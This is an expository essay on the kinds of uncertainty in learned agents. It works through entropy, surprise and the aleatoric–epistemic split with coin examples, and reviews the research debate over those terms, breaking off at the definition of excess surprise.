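# Predictive, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in learned agents, and which of them a hidden state can track

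## What do predictive, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty mean for a learned agent?

Predictive uncertainty is the spread in a forecast. A forecast that gives rain a 50% chance has more of it than one that gives rain a 99% chance. Researchers in statistics and machine learning usually divide it by source. Aleatoric uncertainty (from *alea*, Latin for dice) comes from chance in the process itself, and would remain even for a forecaster who knew exactly how the process works. Epistemic uncertainty (from the Greek for knowledge) comes from not knowing how the process works. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference by asking whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may be just as unsure about that as about a coin toss, but their uncertainty about the word is epistemic because,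 unlike their uncertainty about the coin, it can be removed by looking in a dictionary.

Because a learned agent receives observations one after another, we also need to distinguish its uncertainty from surprise, which is how improbable an observation was under the forecast the agent made before seeing it. The two are easy to confuse, since researchers often take one number from inside a network and call it "the agent's uncertainty" when it might track the spread of the forecast, the ignorance behind it, or only how surprising the last observation was.

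### An agent with fixed weights

Take a neural network that has finished training. Its weights $w$, the numbers that training adjusts, no longer change. The network receives observations $x_1, x_2, \dots$ (camera images, words, sensor readings). After each one it computes a new vector of activations $h_t$, the hidden state, and from that vector it produces a probability for every possible next observation:

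$$h_t = f_w(h_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad p_t(x) = p_w(x_{t+1} = x \mid h_t).$$

If the agent also acts, the action is another input to $f_w$. Because $w$ is fixed, any information the agent gains during the current episode must be stored in $h_t$ to affect later forecasts.

DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning system that learns a model of its environment and then trains its behaviour on simulated experience, fits this scheme fairly closely. In the notation of *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025), a sequence model computes $h_t$ from the previous hidden state, the previous encoded observation and the previous action. A dynamics predictor then forecasts the next encoding from $h_t$ alone, before a third component encodes the actual observation. (DreamerV3's $h_t$ precedes $x_t$, so its numbering differs by one step from the equations above.) One can therefore compare the forecast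 with the encoding of the actual observation.

Most language models are transformers. As Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) describe in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, each token (a word or piece of a word) enters the model as a vector, and every layer adds updates to that vector, some of them computed from earlier positions in the text. The running sum is called the residual stream. At the last layer, a matrix and a normalising function (the softmax) turn it into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. Because a transformer does not pass a single vector from step to step, its "hidden state" means the residual stream at a given layer and position.

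A hidden state may contain thousands of unlabeled numbers. To test whether it encodes some quantity, researchers train a small model called a probe, which is often just a weighted sum $a \cdot h_t + b$. They fit the probe on examples where they already know the quantity, and keep the agent's own weights frozen. A hidden-state signal is any number computed from hidden states and read as a measure of uncertainty, such as the probe's output or the size of the change from $h_{t-1}$ to $h_t$.

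### Entropy before, surprise after

The usual measure of spread is entropy. Roughly, it is the number of yes-or-no questions that an ideal guesser would need, on average, to pin down the outcome. In symbols,

$$H_t = -\sum_x p_t(x) \log_2 p_t(x),$$

in units of bits. A forecast that is certain has entropy 0, a fair coin 1 bit, eight equally likely outcomes 3 bits.

Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to the observation it has now received:

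$$s_{t+1} = -\log_2 p_t(x_{t+1}).$$

An event to which the agent gave a probability of one half yields 1 bit of surprise, and an event with probability 1/1024 yields 10. Other names for the same thing are surprisal and negative log-likelihood. (Bayesian surprise is something else, the distance that an observation moves the agent's beliefs, and *VASE* (2019) sets the two side by side as rival rewards for curious agents.)

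$H_t$ and $s_{t+1}$ have similar formulas but become available at different times. The agent can compute $H_t$ as soon as it has made its forecast, because $H_t$ depends on every possible outcome. It can compute $s_{t+1}$ only after the next observation, because $s_{t+1}$ depends only on the outcome that occurred. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models, averaging surprisal over the tokens the model produced and summing entropy over the whole vocabulary at each step. It also cautions against treating either uncalibrated quantity as the probability that the answer is correct.

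Suppose an agent gives heads a probability of 0.9. Its surprise is 0.152 bits if heads comes up and 3.322 bits if tails does. Entropy is surprise averaged over the agent's own forecast, which here is $0.9 \times 0.152 + 0.1 \times 3.322 = 0.469$ bits, so the surprise on any single toss of this coin differs from the entropy. *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Networks Activations* (2020) calls entropy "expected surprisal" because it is this average.

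Whether surprise averages out to the entropy in the world, and not just by the agent's own reckoning, depends on calibration. An agent is calibrated if, over all the occasions on which it issues a forecast $p$, the outcomes occur with the frequencies in $p$. When they occur with some other frequencies $q$, the average surprise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[-\log_2 p(x)] = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p).$$

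The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $p$ is from $q$. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. *TRACER* (2026), a method for scoring risk in the output of language-model agents, derives this identity token by token. If the agent with the 0.9 forecast faces a fair coin, the entropy of its forecast is still 0.469 bits, but its surprise averages 1.737 bits per toss. Of that, 1 bit comes from the randomness of the fair coin and 0.737 bits from the error in the forecast.

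Calibration does not require much knowledge. Suppose a mint makes coins whose probabilities of heads are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. An agent that predicts heads with probability one half on the first toss of each new coin is perfectly calibrated over the mint's output, and its predictions have 1 bit of entropy and 1 bit of average surprise. But its prediction may be far from a particular coin's actual probability of heads.

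### Chance and ignorance in the same forecast

That agent's 1 bit of uncertainty needs to be split further by source. Let $X$ be the next observation and $M$ the model behind it, meaning a full specification of the probabilities with which the environment produces observations. The agent does not know $M$. At best, it has a belief, which is a distribution over candidate models given what it has observed so far. Its forecast is the average of the candidates' forecasts, weighted by that belief. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (2022) builds its formal agent this way, with hidden variables that set the probabilities of observations and a belief about those variables.

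To split the entropy of such a forecast, take each candidate model in turn, pretend that it is the right one, and compute the entropy the forecast would then have. Average these entropies over the belief. The result is the aleatoric part, the spread that the agent expects to be left with if somebody told it the model. Whatever remains of the total is the epistemic part:

$$\underbrace{H[X]}_{\text{predictive}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{M}\big[H[X \mid M]\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(X; M)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

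The mutual information between observation and model, $I(X;M)$, is the average drop in uncertainty about $X$ from learning $M$. Because mutual information is symmetric, it is also the amount the next observation is expected to reveal about $M$. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, also write it as the average divergence between each model's forecast and the forecast averaged over all models. So if all the candidate models make the same forecast, the epistemic part is zero, however noisy that forecast is.

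The identity comes from information theory. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) traces it to a 1965 text by Ash, and credits Depeweg and colleagues with formalising it and Smith and Gal with popularising it, both in 2018. Wimmer and colleagues note that Houlsby and colleagues had already proposed it in 2011 for active learning, in which a learner chooses which examples to have labelled. For agents, *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) calls uncertainty aleatoric if it persists once the agent knows the function that assigns probabilities to observations, and epistemic if it comes from not knowing that function. In Tetris, uncertainty about the shape of the next piece is aleatoric. If an agent hasn't been told which arcade game it will face, its uncertainty about the rules is epistemic. Nobody disputes the algebra, but researchers disagree about whether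 the identity's two terms should be called aleatoric and epistemic, and *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use these two words for too many different concepts.

So these quantities differ in both timing and source. Entropy is about an observation still to come, while surprise is about one that has arrived. Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty have different sources, and they add up to the predictive entropy.

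Some writers nevertheless speak loosely of surprise as "aleatoric", and it is easy to see how that happens. Networks commonly learn their aleatoric estimates by minimising average surprise. *Deep Learning-Based Metamodeling of Nonlinear Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (2026), for example, has a network output a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ and treats $\sigma^2$ as aleatoric uncertainty. Up to a constant, the surprise of a Gaussian forecast that misses by $r$ is

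$$\frac{r^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2$$

The paper trains on a reweighted version of this loss. Without the reweighting, the loss averaged over many cases with one shared $\sigma^2$ is lowest when $\sigma^2$ equals the average squared error, whatever caused the errors. The paper assumes noise-free data and attributes the "aleatoric" spread mainly to mis-specification of the model, which is epistemic under the definitions above.

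*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) is a milder case. It counts $p(1-p)$ as one sort of aleatoric uncertainty, where $p$ is the probability of the token that the model selected. Like surprise, this quantity depends only on that probability and not on the rest of the forecast. The classification is defensible, because $p(1-p)$ is the variance of the answer to the yes-or-no question "will it be this token?", which is about the future. But $p(1-p)$ differs from surprise. For a token with probability 0.01, it is close to zero, while the surprise is 6.64 bits.

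Calling surprise itself aleatoric is more misleading. Suppose an agent knows that a coin lands heads 99% of the time, and it lands tails. The surprise is 6.64 bits, but the aleatoric uncertainty about that toss was 0.081 bits. If someone had secretly swapped the coin for one that always lands tails, the surprise would still be 6.64 bits, but the aleatoric uncertainty would be zero.

### Two coins

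Suppose two agents forecast a coin flip, each using a distribution over $\theta$, the probability of heads. Agent A's distribution puts all its mass on $\theta = \tfrac12$, which represents knowing that the coin is fair. Agent B has a uniform distribution between 0 and 1 to represent ignorance of the coin's bias. Both give heads a probability of one half, since B's average is $\int_0^1 \theta \, d\theta = \tfrac{1}{2}$. Each therefore has 1 bit of predictive entropy and gets $-\log_2 \tfrac12 = 1$ bit of surprise when heads comes up. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use this pair to show that averaging over models removes the difference between ignorance and chance. They cite the statistician Ronald Fisher, who called not knowing the chances and knowing them to be equal "two quite different states of knowledge".

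The decomposition recovers the difference. A has one candidate model, $\theta = \tfrac12$, with an entropy of 1 bit, so the aleatoric part is 1 bit and the epistemic part is $1 - 1 = 0$. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) notes that any agent committed to a single distribution has zero epistemic uncertainty, since it "pretends to have precise knowledge". The zero depends only on A's own model, so the formula returns it even if the coin is bent.

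For B, every $\theta$ is a candidate, and a coin with bias $\theta$ has entropy $-\theta \log_2 \theta - (1-\theta)\log_2(1-\theta)$. Integration by parts, in natural logarithms, gives

$$\int_0^1 -\theta \ln \theta \, d\theta = \tfrac14,$$

and by symmetry the $(1-\theta)$ term gives another quarter. The average entropy is $\tfrac12$ in natural units, or $0.5/\ln 2 = 0.721$ bits. B's epistemic uncertainty is what is left, $1 - 0.721 = 0.279$ bits. Wimmer and colleagues report the same values, rounded to 0.72 and 0.28, and find the epistemic one strangely low for an agent that knows nothing about the coin. It is low because it measures only what the next toss could reveal, and a single toss reveals little about a bias.

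Now let B watch some tosses. The uniform distribution is a member of a family called the beta distributions, Beta(1,1), and updating it by Bayes' rule is a matter of counting, as *Research Note on Uncertain Probabilities and Abstract Argumentation* (2022) sets out. Each head adds one to the first number and each tail adds one to the second, so ten of each lead to Beta(11,11). B's forecast is again one half, and its predictive entropy is again 1 bit. For a belief of the form Beta($a$,$a$) with whole-number $a$, the average entropy in natural units is the sum of $1/k$ from $k = a+1$ to $k = 2a$. (With $a = 1$ that is the single term $\tfrac12$, as before.) For $a = 11$,

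$$\frac{1}{12} + \frac{1}{13} + \dots + \frac{1}{22} = 0.671, \qquad \frac{0.671}{\ln 2} = 0.968 \text{ bits},$$

and B's epistemic uncertainty has fallen to $1 - 0.968 = 0.032$ bits. The same method handles lopsided sequences:

| | Probability of heads | Predictive (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, at any time | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B, before any toss | 0.5 | 1 | 0.721 | 0.279 |
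| B, after one head | 0.667 | 0.918 | 0.721 | 0.197 |
| B, after ten heads | 0.917 | 0.414 | 0.363 | 0.051 |
| B, after ten heads and ten tails | 0.5 | 1 | 0.968 | 0.032 |

B's forecast and its entropy are the same after the balanced run of twenty tosses as they were at the start, yet almost all of B's epistemic uncertainty is gone. Someone who watched only the entropy would conclude that B had learned nothing. The aleatoric column rises even though the coin never changes, because it holds B's current estimate of how random the coin is, and that estimate goes up as biases near 0 and 1 become less plausible. Such an estimate can be wrong, but *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) develops a stronger form of calibration under which it matches the true randomness on average.

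The same pattern holds for variance, which doesn't involve logarithms. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the variance of a toss is $\tfrac14$ for both agents. For B at the start, this is the sum of $\tfrac16$ from chance and $\tfrac1{12}$ from the spread of $\theta$. After the twenty tosses, the spread of $\theta$ contributes only about 0.011.

We can also tell A and B apart by their forecasts alone if we ask about two tosses at once. A gives two heads in a row a probability of $\tfrac14$. B gives it $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac23 = \tfrac13$, because seeing one head would raise B's forecast of heads on the next toss to $\tfrac23$. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) builds on the fact that joint predictions can separate real ambiguity from a shortage of data, which predictions about one outcome at a time cannot do. B's hidden state must therefore differ from A's even when both give the same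 forecast for the next toss.

### Two sorts of ignorance

B loses its ignorance by watching, with its weights untouched. Not all ignorance is like that.

Ignorance about the situation is epistemic uncertainty that further observations in the current episode or context can reduce while the weights stay fixed. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) gives an example, a game in which a recurrent agent has to decide when to stop collecting evidence and guess. Each episode draws a hidden label, $-1$ or $+1$, and a hidden noise level $\sigma$ between 0.3 and 1.2. If each reading is the label plus noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, then the average of $n$ readings misses the label by about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. At $\sigma = 0.3$ one reading is nearly enough to identify the label, and at $\sigma = 1.2$ the agent needs sixteen to get equally close. More readings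 reduce the agent's uncertainty about the label and the noise level, but they don't reduce the scatter that the next reading would have even if both were known.

*STORI* (2025), a benchmark for agents in stochastic environments, has a formula for this sort of ignorance in terms of variance. Let $b$ be the belief state, the agent's distribution over the unseen state $s$ of the environment given what it has observed. For an observation $o$, an action $a$ and a next state $s'$,

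$$\mathrm{Var}[s' \mid o, a] = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\big[\mathrm{Var}[s' \mid s, a]\big] + \mathrm{Var}_{s \sim b}\big[\mathbb{E}[s' \mid s, a]\big].$$

The average of the variances within each state measures the randomness that remains even when the agent knows which state it is in. The variance of the states' averages comes from not knowing which of several look-alike states the agent is in, and it falls to zero once the agent finds out.

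Ignorance left by training is epistemic uncertainty that exists because the training data did not settle what the weights should be. Take a language model that met almost no Swahili in training, and ask it about "kichwa". Training runs from different random starting points might end in different answers, since nothing in the data favoured one over the other, and reading the question again will not help. More Swahili in the training data would. (A dictionary entry in the prompt would too, for that one word and for as long as it stays in the context, so the line between the two sorts is not perfectly sharp.)

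If $Z$ stands for the situation and $W$ for the weights that better data would have singled out, the chain rule for mutual information splits the epistemic term accordingly:

$$I(X; Z, W) = I(X; W) + I(X; Z \mid W).$$

$I(X;Z \mid W)$ measures ignorance about the situation, and $I(X;W)$ measures the ignorance that remains after training. An agent with fixed weights has only one value of $W$, so it cannot compute $I(X;W)$ by comparing its forecast with the forecasts that other weights would give.

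The coins can illustrate either. A network trained on coins of every bias can learn to behave like B, whose 0.279 bits of epistemic uncertainty are ignorance about the situation. A network trained only on fair coins may behave like A. Given a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, it could keep forecasting one half, and its own estimate of its epistemic uncertainty would be zero. It would then average 1 bit of surprise per toss, while a better-trained network would get down to 0.469.

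| Quantity | Formula | What it is about | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive uncertainty | $H[X]$ | The next observation, whatever the cause of the spread | On average, learning about the model, but only down to the aleatoric part |
| Aleatoric uncertainty | $\mathbb{E}_M[H[X \mid M]]$ | Chance that would remain if the agent knew the right model | Nothing, for the true value; the agent's estimate can move either way |
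| Epistemic uncertainty | $I(X; M)$ | Not knowing which model is right | Further observations (ignorance about the situation) or further training (ignorance left by training) |
| Surprise | $-\log_2 p_t(x_{t+1})$ | The observation that has just arrived | Nothing, after the event; better forecasts lower the average |

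## Where does chance end and ignorance begin?

If aleatoric uncertainty is what remains once the agent knows the right model, its size depends on how much that model includes. Someone who models a coin toss with a single number, the probability of heads, remains unsure of the result even after learning that number. But *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) points out that someone who knew the full physical state of the coin could arguably predict the result better than chance. That person would regard other people's uncertainty about the toss as epistemic.

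### A line that moves with the model

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, treat the choice between the two labels as a modelling choice. They write about risk and reliability in engineering, where "aleatory" is the usual form of the word. They call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory otherwise. They say the two words are unambiguous only "within the confines of a model of analysis", a phrase Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote with approval. Chabridon (2020), in lecture slides for engineers, describes the distinction as the analyst's decision more than a matter of nature.

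According to *The Role of Epistemic Uncertainty Estimations in Seismic Safety Decision Making*, earthquake engineers classify variability from effects their model leaves out as aleatory, and scientific uncertainty about the effects it includes as epistemic. A simpler model leaves out more effects, so it has more aleatory variability and less epistemic uncertainty than a detailed model of the same earthquakes.

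According to Hüllermeier and Waegeman, the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the inputs the learner receives, the outputs it predicts, the hypotheses it can choose among, and the probability distribution that produces the data.

They illustrate the role of the inputs with a learner that has to sort points into two classes. It sees one feature of each point, $x_1$, and over some range of $x_1$ the classes overlap. Suppose the odds in that range are even. More examples will only make the learner surer that they are even, so its 1 bit of uncertainty about the class looks aleatoric. But each point also has a second feature, $x_2$, and with both features in view the classes separate completely. For the class $Y$,

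$$H[Y \mid X_1] = H[Y \mid X_1, X_2] + I(Y; X_2 \mid X_1).$$

In the overlapping range, the left side is 1 bit and the entropy given both features is 0, so the mutual information is 1 bit. Someone who takes $x_1$ as the only input will call that bit aleatoric, and someone who could measure $x_2$ will call it epistemic. Knowing $x_2$ would determine the class in either case, but whoever defines the problem decides whether to include it.

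Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that adding features lowers aleatoric uncertainty but raises epistemic uncertainty, because the learner needs more data to fit the larger model. If the learner goes from one yes-or-no feature to ten, it has to estimate 1,024 probabilities instead of two from the same data.

Uncertainty also depends on the choice of output space. A language model that is certain of a price but divides its probability evenly between writing "10 cents" and "ten cents" has 1 bit of entropy over strings and none over meanings. Liang and colleagues describe the difference between two such wordings as epistemic in one output space and aleatoric in the other. It seems simpler to say that the uncertainty exists over strings but not over meanings.

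Researchers disagree most plainly about uncertainty that comes from the choice of hypotheses. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, an ICLR 2025 blog post by Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, considers a learner whose probability for a label must be a straight-line function of an input $x$ between 0 and 10. The label is 1 when $x$ lies between 2.5 and 7.5, and 0 otherwise. The best straight line is flat at one half, so even with unlimited data the learner's forecast has 1 bit of entropy at every $x$, although $x$ determines the label exactly. Some researchers call this remaining uncertainty aleatoric, because more data can't remove it while the hypotheses stay fixed. Hüllermeier and Waegeman class it as epistemic, because a richer set of hypotheses could.

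An agent can learn a coin's bias from repeated tosses only if the bias stays fixed. Hüllermeier and Waegeman observe that if someone may swap the coin between tosses, the agent may have hardly any way to reduce its uncertainty.

### Data, observation, features and computation

Even these four specifications don't settle whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic when an agent can ask questions. Kirchhof and colleagues consider a chatbot whose user has left necessary details out of a request. The input space is the set of all strings up to some length, and it stays the same throughout the conversation. The uncertainty about the right answer is aleatoric if we hold the conversation so far fixed, because nothing in that string resolves it, but epistemic if we let the conversation continue, because a follow-up question could resolve it. Adapting an argument from Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen,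 they treat the uncertainty as epistemic until the agent stops asking questions, aleatoric after that, and epistemic again if another useful question comes up.

We therefore also have to specify what further information the agent could get. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) makes the general point that reducibility depends heavily on what one counts as knowledge, and compares the dispute to the old one between frequentist and Bayesian statisticians. For a learned agent there are at least four possibilities:

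- More training data can reduce ignorance left by training.
- More observation in the current episode can reduce ignorance about the situation.
- A new feature, such as a depth sensor on a robot that had only a camera, changes what the agent is able to observe. The agent usually needs retraining before it can use the feature.
- More computation brings in nothing from outside, but lets the agent work out what follows from the information it already has.

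Uncertainty from unfinished computation needs its own entry. Suppose an agent has a correct program for computing pi but has not run it as far as the billionth decimal place. Its best forecast for that digit gives each of the ten possible values a probability of one tenth, which is $\log_2 10 = 3.32$ bits of entropy. The digit is not random, and the agent needs no more observations, because the definition of pi already fixes it.

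The entropy decomposition does not account for these 3.32 bits. It describes an ideal reasoner that draws every conclusion its knowledge implies. Such a reasoner gives the true digit a probability of 1, so its predictive, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty about the digit are all zero. The real agent is uncertain because it has not worked out the digit from what it knows.

One could call the 3.32 bits epistemic by treating a run of the program as an experiment with an unknown result. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* partly supports this, because it defines a forecast as the output of whatever learning method the agent uses and does not assume ideal updating. But it measures how much uncertainty falls when new data arrive, and running the same program longer on the same data adds no new data.

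Neural networks are often uncertain about answers that their input fully determines. When a prompt asks for the product of two long numbers, a single pass through the network performs a limited number of steps and may leave probability spread over many answers. Writing out the working, training on a table of products, or using a calculator could each narrow the answers down, so a single uncertainty may be reducible in several ways.

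### Two words for many quantities

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* attributes much of the confusion to vocabulary. Researchers use "aleatoric" for the entropy a forecast would have after unlimited data, for the entropy of the process that generates the training data, for the entropy of the test data, and for the average entropy of the candidate models' forecasts. They use "epistemic" for the fall in entropy that unlimited data would bring, for the spread of belief over the model's parameters, and for mutual information. These quantities can coincide in special cases but generally differ.

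Parameter spread is the easiest to separate from the others. Swapping two units in a layer of a network, along with their connections, changes the weights but leaves every prediction the same. A belief divided evenly between the two arrangements has 1 bit of entropy over parameters, but that entropy has no effect on predictions.

Mutual information can differ from the eventual fall in entropy. Agent B, with its uniform belief about a coin's bias, started with 1 bit of predictive entropy, of which 0.721 was aleatoric and 0.279 was epistemic (the mutual information). If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, endless tossing would bring the entropy down to 0.469 bits, a fall of 0.531. If the coin is fair, the entropy won't fall at all in the long run, and if it has two heads, the entropy will fall by the full 1 bit. The mutual information of 0.279 bits is the average of these falls over all the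 biases that the agent considers possible, so it is an estimate based on the agent's beliefs and may be far off for a particular coin. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* found large errors of this kind in simulations with only a few observations, even though the models were simple enough for exact inference.

Wimmer and colleagues object to the aleatoric term on similar grounds. The average entropy over candidate models is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true randomness. An agent that knows nothing about the coin can conclude only that a toss has between 0 and 1 bit of true randomness, and reporting 0.721 bits suggests that the agent knows more than it does.

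*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* proposes starting from a decision and a loss function, which assigns a cost to each combination of action and outcome, instead of from the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic". An agent's uncertainty is then the loss it expects from the action that looks best to it. This is variance if the loss is squared error, and entropy if the loss is surprise. How much of the uncertainty is reducible also depends on how the agent learns and gathers data. If an agent's data-gathering policy never tosses a coin, the agent has no reducible uncertainty about that coin, however ignorant it is. A particular batch of data can also increase uncertainty. An agent that has seen ten heads in a row, and then learns from a long run of tosses that the coin is fair, ends up with a more spread-out forecast than before.

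Wimmer and colleagues accept the decomposition's ingredients but question whether mutual information behaves as a measure of ignorance should. They list several properties they would want, including that epistemic uncertainty be greatest when the agent's belief is uniform over all possible models, because a uniform belief is the usual way to represent complete ignorance.

Mutual information fails this requirement. Suppose an agent knows its coin came from a box of trick coins, half with two heads and half with two tails. Its forecast of heads is $\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times 0 = \tfrac12$, so its predictive entropy is 1 bit. Each coin always lands the same way, so the average entropy, the aleatoric part, is 0. The epistemic part is therefore $1 - 0 = 1$ bit, the maximum for a coin. It is only 0.279 bits for the agent with the uniform belief, so by this measure, ruling out every bias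 except two would make an agent more than three times as ignorant.

The table adds an agent that considers eleven biases equally likely (0, 0.1, ..., 1). It also adds a column for the logarithm of the number of candidates, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman mention as a common measure of uncertainty for sets.

| Belief about the coin | Predictive (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic, as mutual information (bits) | Log of number of candidates (bits) |
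|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over all biases | 1 | 0.721 | 0.279 | unbounded |
| Eleven equally likely biases | 1 | 0.644 | 0.356 | 3.46 |
| Two heads or two tails | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Mutual information and the number of candidates rank the three beliefs in opposite orders. Using variance instead of entropy would not help, since the variance of the bias is $\tfrac1{12}$ for the uniform belief and $\tfrac14$ for the trick coins.

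Mutual information gives the agent with the trick coin 1 bit of epistemic uncertainty, even though a single toss would reveal which sort of coin it has and remove all doubt about later tosses. That value correctly measures how much ignorance contributes to the forecast, since all of the agent's uncertainty about the next toss comes from ignorance, but it is a poor measure of how many possibilities the agent has yet to rule out. Kirchhof and colleagues use the same two-point belief to show that well-grounded definitions contradict each other. Epistemic uncertainty is maximal if it means disagreement among the candidates, and close to zero if it means how many candidates are left. A third definition, distance from the training data, can't assign a value without knowing what that data was. Kirchhof and colleagues also cite benchmarks in which estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty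 rise and fall together, but the definitions disagree about the trick coin even when everything can be computed exactly.

### Agents that can ask

Most machine-learning researchers know little about the process that produces photographs or prose, so they use "the model" to mean the trained function or the class of functions it belongs to. For them, epistemic uncertainty usually means uncertainty about the parameters after training, as *Machine Learning* (2025) observes in comparing their usage with that of physicists.

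That meaning works badly for an agent that takes instructions in ordinary language. If someone asks a language model for the capital of Georgia, it might give half its probability to Tbilisi and half to Atlanta because "Georgia" could be the country or the US state. Retrained copies of the model, with different parameters, might all make the same forecast. The whole 1 bit of uncertainty would then count as aleatoric, even though the user could remove it with one word.

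Nguyen-Hien and colleagues propose to call an uncertainty epistemic if some available experiment could reduce it, where an experiment is anything whose result the agent could observe. For a prompt $x$, an answer $Y$ and some additional context $C$, the reducible part is

$$I(Y; C \mid x) = H[Y \mid x] - \mathbb{E}_{C}\big[H[Y \mid x, C]\big].$$

If $C$ is a clarification of the question about Georgia, this comes to $1 - 0 = 1$ bit. $C$ could also be the prompt template or a set of worked examples, and each choice measures a different source of uncertainty. Varying the model's parameters instead gives epistemic uncertainty in its usual machine-learning sense.

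Under this proposal, some labels in earlier work look odd. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues discuss a 2024 method by Hou and colleagues that generates several clarifications of a question and measures how far the entropy drops when the model receives one. Hou and colleagues call this drop aleatoric because the ambiguity lies in the data, but they also suggest removing it by asking the user for a clarification. In another 2024 method, Ling and colleagues use "aleatoric" for uncertainty that a better choice of worked examples would reduce and "epistemic" for uncertainty that remains whichever examples the prompt contains.

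Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call uncertainty "effectively" aleatoric if no listed source can reduce it, and a large amount of it gives the model grounds to abstain. They are mistaken, though, that the reductions from different sources add up if the sources are independent of each other given the prompt. Suppose the answer is "yes" exactly when two independent yes-or-no clarifications agree. Either clarification alone leaves the odds even and so reduces the uncertainty by 0 bits, but the two together settle the answer and reduce it by 1 bit. Someone who tested the sources one at a time would wrongly conclude that the uncertainty was irreducible. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that their approach also requires researchers to think of the candidate sources in advance.

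Kirchhof and colleagues would rather sort uncertainties by their sources and by the tasks for which people need them. For language models, they point to ambiguous sentences, ambiguous references and missing context. An agent can fix some of these by asking a follow-up question or retrieving a document. They also want agents to express uncertainty in the wording of an answer, or in the tone of a spoken one. They still accept the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic", but ask anyone who uses them to define them immediately.

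### What the distinction is for

Defenders of the distinction reply that it guides decisions. Suppose you must guess the meaning of "kichwa" or the result of a fair coin toss, and you have a 50% chance of being right in either case. You win a point if you are right and lose one if you are wrong, so a guess is worth 0 points on average. For 0.2 points, you may consult a dictionary first. Doing so raises the average to 0.8 for the word but lowers it to $-0.2$ for the coin. If you knew only the probabilities, you couldn't tell when to consult the dictionary.

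Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that the source of the uncertainty may be irrelevant to an agent that has to decide immediately. They defend the distinction for agents that can refuse, delay or look for more information. If information is reasonably easy to get, it makes sense to gather it, and otherwise the agent can hedge or abstain. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen also consider the distinction useful in practice, although they deny that it is fixed by nature. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, go further, holding that the two kinds of uncertainty have different sources and fundamentally different meanings. Their example is the wind load on a building. The wind is random, but engineers estimate its statistics from historical records, so those estimates are also uncertain and improve with more data.

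*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, though a critical paper, offers some experimental support for the practical defence. In its active-learning experiments, choosing examples by mutual information led to better predictions than choosing them by total predictive entropy, even though mutual information tended to be the worse estimate of how far entropy would eventually fall. The proposed explanation is that active learners gather data in small steps, and mutual information is a better guide to what the next example will reveal about the parameters than to the effect of unlimited data.

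These arguments support a distinction that depends on the information available. If using the dictionary meant losing more than a point, or there were no dictionary, the word and the coin would call for the same decision. The interpretation of a hidden-state signal also depends on the available information. Suppose a probe on a language model has a high output for the question about Georgia, and the output drops when the user names the country. The uncertainty it tracks is epistemic relative to a clarification from the user, but a comparison of retrained models might show no epistemic uncertainty at all. So the claim "this signal tracks epistemic uncertainty" is incomplete unless it specifies the model it is relative to and the source of information that would reduce the uncertainty.

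## What does surprise say about uncertainty?

An agent is more or less uncertain at every moment, but only particular observations surprise it. *Information Theoretic Characterization of Uncertainty Distinguishes Surprise From Accuracy Signals*, a brain-imaging study, calls surprise "stimulus-bound" and notes that it requires memory, because it involves comparing an observation with an earlier expectation. An agent may also remember having been surprised, but its uncertainty may have risen, fallen or stayed the same since then.

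A single surprise is also weak evidence of how uncertain the agent was beforehand. An outcome with a probability of one half always carries 1 bit of surprise, but the entropy of the forecast can vary. For a fair coin toss, the entropy is 1 bit. Another machine might show a blank screen half the time and otherwise one of 1,024 equally likely pictures. The blank screen also carries 1 bit of surprise, but each picture carries 11 bits, so the entropy of the forecast is $\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times 11 = 6$ bits.

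### Excess surprise

An obvious correction is to subtract the amount of surprise that the agent expected. Excess surprise is the surprise at an observation minus the entropy of the forecast:

$$e_{t+1} = s_{t+1} - H_t.$$

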